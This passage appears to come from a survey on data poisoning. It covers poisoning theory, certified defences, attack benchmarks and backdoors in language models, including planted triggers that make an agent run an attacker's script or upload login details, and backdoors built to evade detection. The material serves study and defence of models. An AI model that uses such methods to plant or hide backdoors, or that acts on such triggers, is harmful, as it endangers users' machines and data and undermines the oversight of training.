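So far the learner has trained once on a fixed dataset. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset. It considers methods that fit the newest data while penalising large changes to the previous model. A defence succeeds if the model's error approaches the lowest possible error as more tasks arrive.

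Averaging a long series of readings with a true value of 0 gives a simple picture of their results. Suppose an attacker changes every tenth reading:

- Adding 1 each time moves the average to 0.1, and further readings do not correct this.
- Adding random errors of a fixed typical size, which average out to zero, does no lasting harm because the errors cancel.
- If the random errors grow quickly enough with the length of the series, they no longer cancel sufficiently, and the average stays uncertain.

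Hu and Duan proved that, for some problems, none of the methods they consider can guarantee success if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks and either shifts the data in a consistent direction or uses errors that grow in this way. A consistent shift can look just like a genuine change in the data.

Defenses are possible in the other cases, under their assumptions. If random errors stay small enough, adjusting the penalty limits their effect. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can try to detect and reject them, even if the changes are very large. But a sudden change in the model may come from either a poisoned task or a clean task correcting earlier poison. Hu and Duan's test compares the last two updates to cancel the influence of older tasks.

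The impossibility result does not cover methods that store old examples and train on them again. Hu and Duan tested such methods only in experiments.

### From the theorems to a real dataset

For someone defending a real system, the theorems are more useful for showing what makes poisoning dangerous than for calculating how much of it is safe. For a linear spam filter with 1,000 features, Hanneke and colleagues' upper limit exceeds 100% once more than 23 emails in a million are poisoned. A real filter may withstand far more, because the limit must hold for even the least favourable source of data. Levine and Feizi's vote uses neural networks, which can have far larger VC dimensions than the filter, yet it kept a certified accuracy of 50% on handwritten digits with changes equal to about 0.75% of the training set.

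A defender can instead bound the risk using certificates and trusted test data. If 3% of predictions on those data are wrong and 5% lack a certificate for the assumed poisoning budget, the targeted-poisoning risk on those data is at most 8%. This bound holds even if no rule is always right.

The limits based on the VC dimension also do not account for computing time. A learner that achieves the best possible error may be too slow to use, as in the tasks Blanc and colleagues constructed for nasty noise.

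Some robustness theorems do not cover poisoning. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that a vote among models trained on random subsamples can learn from a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, whereas the number in the best earlier guarantee grew exponentially. The attacker in this theorem alters test inputs but not training data, so the result gives no protection against poisoning.

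### Computing the exact robustness of a dataset

Measuring the robustness of a particular dataset is also hard. Gupta and colleagues, who proved the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier, define robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the attacker's label.

The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a poisoning problem. The hard problem is to choose as few junctions as possible on a road map so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues create one training example for each junction and one for each road. They arrange the features so that changing the test input's label requires flipping, for every road, either the road's own label or the label of a junction at one of its ends. Flipping a road's label never takes fewer flips than flipping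 a junction's, so the smallest attack flips as many labels as there are junctions in the smallest choice. A fast way of computing robustness would therefore also solve the road problem quickly.

Gupta and colleagues calculate two bounds instead. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into small parts, find the exact number of label changes each part needs and add them up. Any classifier that achieves the attacker's aim on the whole dataset must also achieve it on every part, so the total cannot exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count how many original examples it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

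The table shows averages over all test inputs for four of their 15 datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews, with features from a language model | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census records, predicting income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The bounds are often far apart. On the census data, the lower bound was 0 for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them. The upper bounds still reveal some weak points. For one image of the digit 0, changing two training labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit all the labels and classify the image as a 4.

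A high lower bound does not certify an ordinary learner, because the definition requires a perfect fit. Suppose every linear classifier makes at least 500 mistakes on the original training set. Every test input then has a robustness of at least 500 by this definition. But a learner that accepts training mistakes might change its answer on a borderline input after a few label flips.

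## What does it show when a defence survives the attacks it was tested on?

Researchers usually test a defence by running a chosen attack against it with a chosen budget. For an indiscriminate attack, they measure the drop in accuracy compared with training on clean data. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Training involves chance, so a careful tester repeats the procedure with different random seeds.

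A failed attack can be evidence that a defence is resilient, but not proof. The evidence is stronger if the attack was more likely to expose a weak defence. Suppose half of all new defences have a serious weakness. One attack exposes 90% of the weak ones, another exposes 10%, and neither succeeds against a sound defence. A defence that survives the first attack has a 9% chance of being weak. If it has survived only the second, the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% before testing.

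The tester also needs to run the attack without the defence. If the attack does no harm then either, the tester can't tell from the result whether the defence works.

### Attacks designed to get past a defence

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic ways of cleaning a training set. Each removes the most unusual 5% of the examples in each class. Two of them are the sphere and slab rules described earlier. The other three measure how unusual an example is by its:

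- loss under a model trained on all the received data;
- distance from the nearest other examples;
- poor fit to the few main patterns that explain most of the variation in the data.

The five checks stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The researchers then developed three attacks that take data cleaning into account. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which check the defender would use. The researchers therefore ran each attack against all five checks and counted only the lowest error. With 3% poison, the error of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

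The checks work well against faulty sensors and similar accidents, which produce isolated odd examples. But an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each looks normal compared with the others.

The table compares the three attacks on the Enron emails. The times are for attacks on the sphere rule.

| Attack | Error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence attack | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
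| KKT attack | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max attack | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

A tester who stopped the influence attack after an hour would have recorded an error below 17%, while the KKT attack reached 17% in under half a minute. The min-max attack is adapted from one from 2017. The loss check held the error from the older attack to 10.0%, so a tester who used only that attack would have missed more than half of the damage.

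On the handwritten ones and sevens, the influence attack with 3% poison hardly changed the error. That fits the limit Steinhardt and colleagues calculated in 2017, which indicates that no attack of that size can do much harm to this dataset when the defender uses both the sphere and slab rules. With 30% poison, the influence attack raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, but the specialised attack from 2017 had raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor settings or the search method itself may explain the difference.

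The attacks also depended on knowing the learner. When the defender used a training algorithm or loss function that the attacker did not expect, the loss check prevented much of the damage, but the other four checks still failed.

### How the setup changes the result

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, examined how much published success rates depend on the experimental setup. They reproduced four attacks in setups close to the original ones, then changed one feature at a time. Most of the attacks became much less effective:

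- The feature collision attack succeeded in 92% of trials at first, but in 51% when training included randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which is standard practice.
- The same attack succeeded in only 7% of trials if someone flipped the target image left to right.
- A hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18% on a more modern type of network.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tests all attacks under the same conditions: the attacker poisons 1% of the training images and can make only small changes to each. In the "transfer" tests, the network has already learned general features from other images, and the victim trains only the last layer on 2,500 photographs from CIFAR-10. In the "from scratch" test, the victim trains the whole network on all 50,000. The table shows attack success rates.

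| Attack | Setup close to the original | Transfer, network known to the attacker | Transfer, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

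The low success rates show that many attacks are fragile, but not that the victims are safe. A tester who ran only the first five attacks would have concluded that fewer than 3% of attacks succeed when a network trains from scratch, but Witches' Brew succeeded about ten times as often as the best of those five.

Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a success rate of 69%, this is 4.6 percentage points with 100 trials but 15 points with ten. The original paper on the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten randomised trials. On a larger image dataset, three of the attacks in the benchmark never succeeded in 25 trials with models trained from scratch, but an attack with a true success rate of 11% would fail all 25 trials about 5% of the time.

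Results on a small dataset may not carry over to a large one, even if the poisoned share stays the same. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the number of images, the attacks' success rates changed without a consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope succeeded more often depended on the size of the dataset.

### Easy and hard targets

An average over random targets can hide large differences between them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Witches' Brew attack to try to make a network mislabel 100 photographs of planes, testing every pairing of a photograph with one of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate over these 900 pairings was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the pairings, but in three or fewer for 17%.

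The benchmark's figure for the same attack was 26%, also on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Its attacker knew only one of the three types of network that the victims used, while the attacker in the newer experiments knew the network type and the training procedure. The choice of targets and the length of training differed too.

Xu and colleagues found a way to predict which images are hard to poison without attacking them. They trained the network 100 times on clean data and recorded how often it labelled each image correctly throughout training. Among the planes, the average attack success rate was 47% for the 50 images labelled correctly most often and 94% for the 50 labelled correctly least often. The network's final confidence could not replace this measure, because in one comparison it averaged more than 99.8% for two groups of planes whose attack success rates were 47% and 91%. The method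 did not work reliably on a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 images in each, perhaps because the network had not learned them well enough.

The attack's success also depends on the poisoning budget. For photographs of dogs, the attack with 1% poison succeeded more than 96% of the time on both the hard and the easy images. With 0.1% poison, it succeeded 26% of the time on the hard images and 66% on the easy ones.

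Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report attack success rates on the images that are hardest to poison as a "worst case". This is the worst case for the attacker. To show that a defence is strong, evaluators should instead test the images that are easiest to poison, and for each image the wrong label that is easiest to induce.

### Why average accuracy often barely moves

Indiscriminate attacks on neural networks have been much less successful than targeted ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added 3% poison to two standard image datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the best older attack they tested and their own attack each removed.

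| Dataset and model | Accuracy on clean data | Loss from the best older attack | Loss from the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Digits, small image network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 69.44% | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (a deeper network) | 94.95% | 2.05 | 5.54 |

The older attack in the second row took 2,153 hours to do 0.09 points of damage, while the new one ran for 75 hours. Adding as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones did only 0.07 points of damage to the small image network, so any defence would appear to survive an attack that weak.

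A neural network may survive poisoning because it is hard to poison or because the attacks are still weak. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with changing a trained model's parameters directly. A direct change half as large as the parameters lowered the digit network's accuracy by 25 points. Poisoning changed the parameters by more, 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Harmful parameters therefore exist, but poisoned data may not be able to produce them.

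For some models, one can prove this. Training settles where the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel out. Suppose an attacker wants logistic regression to end up with particular parameters w. Multiply the average clean gradient at w by w (as an inner product) and call the result c. If c is positive, the poisoned examples must contribute −c to cancel it. In logistic regression, no single example can contribute less than about −0.28, whatever its content. If the number of poisoned examples is a fraction ε of the number of clean ones, the attacker therefore needs

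ε ≥ c/0.28.

If c is 0.014, for example, no attack with less than 5% poison can produce w. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single example with extreme values can have an unlimited effect.

This rules out one harmful model at a time. An attacker who cannot reach w may still reach another model that is almost as bad, and checking every harmful model may take too much computation. Weak attacks were also part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues did considerably more damage once they aimed for well-chosen parameters.

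The damage from poisoning also depends on the dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* tested four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. With 3% poison, the error rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling ones from sevens, by about 9 for telling dogs from fish, and by over 30 for the Enron emails. The paper proves that linear classifiers can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has a limited choice of poisoned examples.

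A simple filter illustrates these conditions. It gives every email a score and puts its cutoff halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Legitimate emails score between −2 and 2, with an average of 0. The training set has 100 spam emails, which score between 8 and 12, with an average of 10. The cutoff is 5. An attacker adds three emails labelled spam:

- If scores cannot go below −20, the attacker can lower the spam average to 9.1 and the cutoff to 4.6. The filter still makes no mistakes.
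- If legitimate emails varied more and some scored 4.8, the same attack would make the filter block them.
- If scores can go down to −1,000, the attacker can lower the cutoff to −9.7, and the filter blocks all legitimate mail.

A model can have low error on clean data and still be vulnerable to poisoning. The Enron dataset remained highly vulnerable even without the 3% of emails that were hardest to classify, those closest to the boundary between the classes. Data cleaning can help because it limits which poisoned examples the attacker can use.

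A model that resists indiscriminate attacks can also still be vulnerable to targeted ones. Lu and colleagues found that convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were the hardest of their digit-recognition models to poison indiscriminately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more accurate models such as convolutional networks were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones. They suggest that models that memorise their training data are easier to mislead about a particular input. Two common ways of reducing memorisation, randomly hiding parts of the input and penalising large parameters, did not help.

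### Defences and attacks in 2026

*SAGE* tests its own defence, the one that relies on a few verified examples, against seven published attacks. On CIFAR-10, the defence found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test without a trigger. It limited the attack success rate to at most 5% and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The discarded share matters because throwing away nearly all the data also stops an attack. In the backdoor tests, the only rival method with a significantly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

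All seven attacks are older than SAGE, so these tests don't show how it would perform against an attack designed to evade it. The defender also needs a few verified poisoned images from the attack in progress, which may be hard to obtain. According to the paper, professional inspectors in an earlier experiment missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

An attacker can sometimes defeat a defence without knowing what it is. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number. Their attack balances damage against the risk of detection and is designed as if the model had no defence. It still got past the leading defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Most of these defences require an estimate of the share of the data that is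 poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm the model even when the data are clean.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore propose BayesClean, a defence that does not need that estimate. It evaluates each example by how well it fits the model's prediction, allowing for the uncertainty of that prediction. BayesClean did better than earlier defences when there was a lot of poison and it was hard to detect. But the attacker in these experiments does not know which defence the victim uses, so an attack designed for BayesClean might do more harm.

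Some defenders look for traces of poison in the trained model. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, shows that such a trace can disappear while a backdoor keeps working. The analysis uses kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks, and measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. For a tight cluster of poisoned examples,

size of the trace = R × (effect of the poison)²,

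where R depends on how similar the poisoned examples are to the input with the trigger. For one common type of kernel, when the two are already close, making the distance between them ten times smaller makes R a hundred times smaller. The effect of the poison hardly changes.

Experiments on deep image networks showed a similar gap. As the share of poisoned training data grew, the backdoor began to work before the trace became visible. Penalising the model's sensitivity to its input weakened the backdoor, but stronger penalties always lowered accuracy on clean images.

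### Making a test more informative

Researchers can test systems too large for useful proofs. The exact certificates described earlier cover only very small models, whereas Lu and colleagues attacked a whole ResNet-18 trained on tens of thousands of images.

A tester can also give the attacker only the knowledge a real attacker would have. In the benchmark's transfer test, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time against a known network and 8.5% of the time against an unknown one. For a company that keeps its network secret, 8.5% may be the better estimate of the risk from this attack. That risk is still not negligible if the attacker has many possible targets, because 30 independent attempts would have about a 93% chance of at least one success.

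An attack designed for the defence is more informative than an old one, but the tester should also report how long the search for a damaging attack ran and how the damage grew during it. If the damage was still growing when the search stopped, a longer search would probably have found a more damaging attack. If it had levelled off, the search may have come close to the maximum or become stuck, as the influence attack sometimes does. Running several different search methods helps to distinguish these cases.

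Researchers can also test an attack's strength by comparing it with a proved limit. Suppose a solver proves that the worst attack on a small dataset causes 12 errors. An attack that causes 11 is a better test of a large system than one that causes four. But an attack that does well on a small problem may not do well on a larger one. One older attack had been effective with 1,000 training digits, but when Lu and colleagues used the full dataset, it lowered the small image network's accuracy by just 0.09 points. Their own attack did 12 times as much damage with the same budget.

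## What can be claimed about large language models?

Exact certificates have so far covered a few hundred training examples, whereas a large language model trains on billions of words. Its developers pretrain it on text from the web, where anyone can publish, then post-train it on smaller, selected datasets to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nearly all the evidence about poisoning in pretraining comes from attack experiments, and proofs of protection exist mainly for post-training.

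### 250 documents

In 2025, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data, in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and on twice that amount. The team repeated every combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds.

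Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. To test for it, the researchers had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

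The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but did not need more poisoned documents. 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rises only from about 30 to about 34. They warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.

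### Budgets stated as a percentage

These results show that a percentage of the training data is a poor way to set a poisoning budget for backdoors. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a budget of 0.001% allows about 71 of them for a 600-million-parameter model, fewer than the 100 that failed, and about 1,500 for a 13-billion-parameter model, six times the 250 that succeeded. A developer who found no backdoor in the small model at 0.001% could not assume the large model is safe at that percentage. Extra clean data may even strengthen some kinds of poison, as Clarke and colleagues found.

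One person could write 250 documents, but the documents also have to get into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant text through public discussion pages. It also introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of this text survives web crawling and the developers' filters.

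Percentages still make sense for indiscriminate attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the perplexity of clean text under the resulting model. Compared with a matching clean model, perplexity rose by a fraction of roughly

C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If these stay the same, cutting the poisoned share tenfold divides the damage by 10^a.

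The exponent a was not a whole number, as it would be in a smooth model. There, a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean loss should rise with ε² because it is flat at its minimum. Halder and colleagues suggest that a model learns a lot from rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples protects against poison but also discards useful information. The researchers prove that balancing protection against lost information can produce a fractional exponent, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

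### The number depends on the backdoor and the training

The number 250 applies to one backdoor, which is simple and mostly harmless. Other backdoors have needed fewer or more poisoned examples:

- In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 were enough during fine-tuning to make models answer harmful requests with "Sure" when a trigger was present. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.
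- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to upload the user's login details once the system date reached 2026. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. No run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned.

Whether a poisoning attack counts as a success also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer "Sure" and then stop. The attack would count as a success if the evaluator measured agreement, even though almost none of the model's answers were harmful.

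The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90. In the pretraining experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed, but someone might design 100 that succeed.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued pretraining it on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers then brought the rate close to zero. But these examples directly contradict the backdoor, and a developer who does not know about it may not have any.

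Ordinary safety training can also help against backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal gave an attack success rate of over 90%. Later preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated this kind of backdoor.

### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a far more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The post-training included preference training and practice on tasks with checkable answers.

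The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it, which gives the attacker control of the user's machine. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. The other was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to insert into text the agent reads.

The reported success rate of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. The table also shows the rate for single attempts. All figures are averages over three training runs.

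| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare marks, any of 32 attempts | Rare marks, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The first way of counting applies when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success. The second better estimates what happens when an agent encounters the trigger once. One cannot calculate either figure from the other, because some prompts set off the backdoor much more easily than others. If every prompt with the rare marks had a 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of the prompts would have set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

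The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Some documents showed conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. Others stated this rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. With the file path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model over 32 attempts was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. A tester who tried only the conversations might have concluded that clean post-training removes nearly all the danger.

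This attack also took far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 of these short documents. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the attack success rate was zero. With 50,000 documents and the rare marks, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, where one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, which is too little evidence to tell whether this backdoor also needs a nearly constant number of documents.

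Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they studied, because attack success rose with model size in all their main experiments. They could not test this, since the commercial models are orders of magnitude larger.

### Why ordinary test scores miss backdoors

As with the backdoored spam filter, ordinary tests cannot detect a backdoor in a language model because they do not contain the trigger.

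The experiments match this. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's.

The model with the higher score can be the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, once with 100 of them poisoned and once with none. The poisoned model answered 75% of 100 easy science questions correctly, and the unpoisoned one answered 50%. The original model had scored 95%, so fine-tuning lowered accuracy in both cases. They suggest that the poisoned dataset did less harm because it was more varied.

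### Stability and validity

A certificate would cover triggers that nobody has thought of, but the certificates described so far are for classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, define two guarantees for generated text. For a prompt x and an attack class T(D), they can be written as follows:

- Stability: the first L tokens of the answer are the same for A(D′) as for A(D), for every D′ in T(D).
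- Validity: A(D′) does not produce a named harmful text, for any D′ in T(D).

Ghitu and Wicker use partition voting to prove either one, with the models voting on one token at a time. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the answer to a harmful request. "I" gets eight votes, "Sorry" seven, "That" five and "Sure" none. "I", "Sorry" and "That" all begin refusals.

An attacker who controls one model can move its vote from "I" to "Sorry", which then wins by eight to seven. The first token is therefore not stable against even one change to the training data. But the change of token does no harm, because the model still refuses.

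Making "Sure" win is much harder. The attacker's best strategy is always to take votes from the current leader. Moving three votes from "I" and two from "Sorry" to "Sure" leaves all four words with five votes each, and a sixth puts "Sure" ahead. If "Sure" loses ties, the answer is valid against five changes. Validity can tolerate more poison than stability because the attacker has to make one particular word win, whereas any other word winning is enough to break stability.

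Certifying longer texts takes more care, because changing one token changes the input the models use to vote on the next. For stability, a text is certified only up to the number of training-data changes that its least robust token withstands. If four tokens withstand 9, 6, 3 and 7 changes, the first two together withstand 6 and all four withstand 3. For validity, the models vote as if they had already written the beginning of the harmful text, and the proof checks whether the attacker can force that text's next token.

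A validity certificate covers only the texts listed in it. A certificate that rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". Validity certificates therefore work best when the possible outputs form a short list, such as the tools an agent may use.

### Certified budgets and their cost

Ghitu and Wicker tested such an agent with 50,000 fine-tuning examples split into 500 parts. They counted every valid tool call other than the agent's own as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to induce one of these calls. Each replacement counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a guarantee against 248 changes covers 124 replacements. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

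In a second test, they trained three small models on people's preferences between helpful and harmless answers, with the data split into 20 parts. The table shows the share of test prompts for which a simple vote guaranteed the first token.

| Model | Stable, 5 changes | Valid, 5 changes | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 99.1% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 98.5% | 9.6% | 26.2% |
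| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 95.6% | 22.5% | 38.6% |

Here the attacker can use different changes for each prompt. If the attacker must use the same nine changes against 100 prompts at once, at least 92% of the prompts keep their validity guarantee for all three models.

The guarantees covered only short texts. Even with a run-off between the two leading tokens, which strengthens the guarantee, the stable part of an answer averaged about eight tokens for one change and about one token for nine changes. Validity guarantees reached 20 to 25 tokens into the harmful answer for one change and eight or nine tokens for nine changes. When the same changes had to work against 100 prompts, the validity guarantees reached at least 21 tokens, even for nine changes.

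Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond any budget they could certify. The attack made models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger. In the cases where it worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. This shows empirical robustness to one attack, but voting may not explain the whole drop. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each voting model for only 250, and the shorter training alone may have made the voting models learn the backdoor less well.

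Voting also takes a lot of computation. Running 500 models one after another on one graphics card took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but it lowered the median budget from 249 to 163 changes and accuracy from 67% to 54%.

### Pretraining is outside these certificates

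All 500 models in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, and the certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model had contained a backdoor, all 500 might have cast the same harmful vote, and the harmful result would have been certified as robust.

Extending the vote to pretraining looks impractical. If 250 poisoned documents each reach a different model, outvoting them takes at least 501 models, even if all the models agree on clean data. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models would leave each with about 0.5 billion. That is about 4% of what a model with only 600 million parameters would normally get in their experiment.

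Differential privacy can also be applied to pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that its developers pretrained entirely with this method. They present the guarantee as protection for personal data, but it also implies the earlier limit on poisoning. When δ is 0, k changes can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε). To keep 250 changes from more than doubling the loss, ε would have to be below 0.003. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of e^250, which is too large to be useful.

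### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but those known so far require more than poisoned data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved.

In one construction, the company adds a hidden check to the finished model. The check reads a few unimportant digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a digital signature. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature changes the decision. If the bank can only submit applications and see the results, finding even one affected application is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing other customers' altered applications does not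 help.

In another construction, the bank can inspect the whole model and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on clean data but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple networks no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

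Neither attack changes the training data, so neither belongs to any attack class T(D) used so far. A learner can be provably resilient to poisoning even when the company that runs it plants a backdoor. Certificates that fix the random choices in advance therefore also depend on who made them.

Poisoning gives an attacker less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. For instance, the attacker pairs every input that fits the rule with a harmful answer and every other input with a normal one. If training on m such examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with their own m labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker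 cannot install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

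The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and has about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples with triggers. It does not provide a method for finding the first trigger. Kaneko tried an existing search method on backdoors that require several secret phrases to appear together. The defender could recover rules with up to eight phrases, but usually needed more examples than when the true labels were available. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

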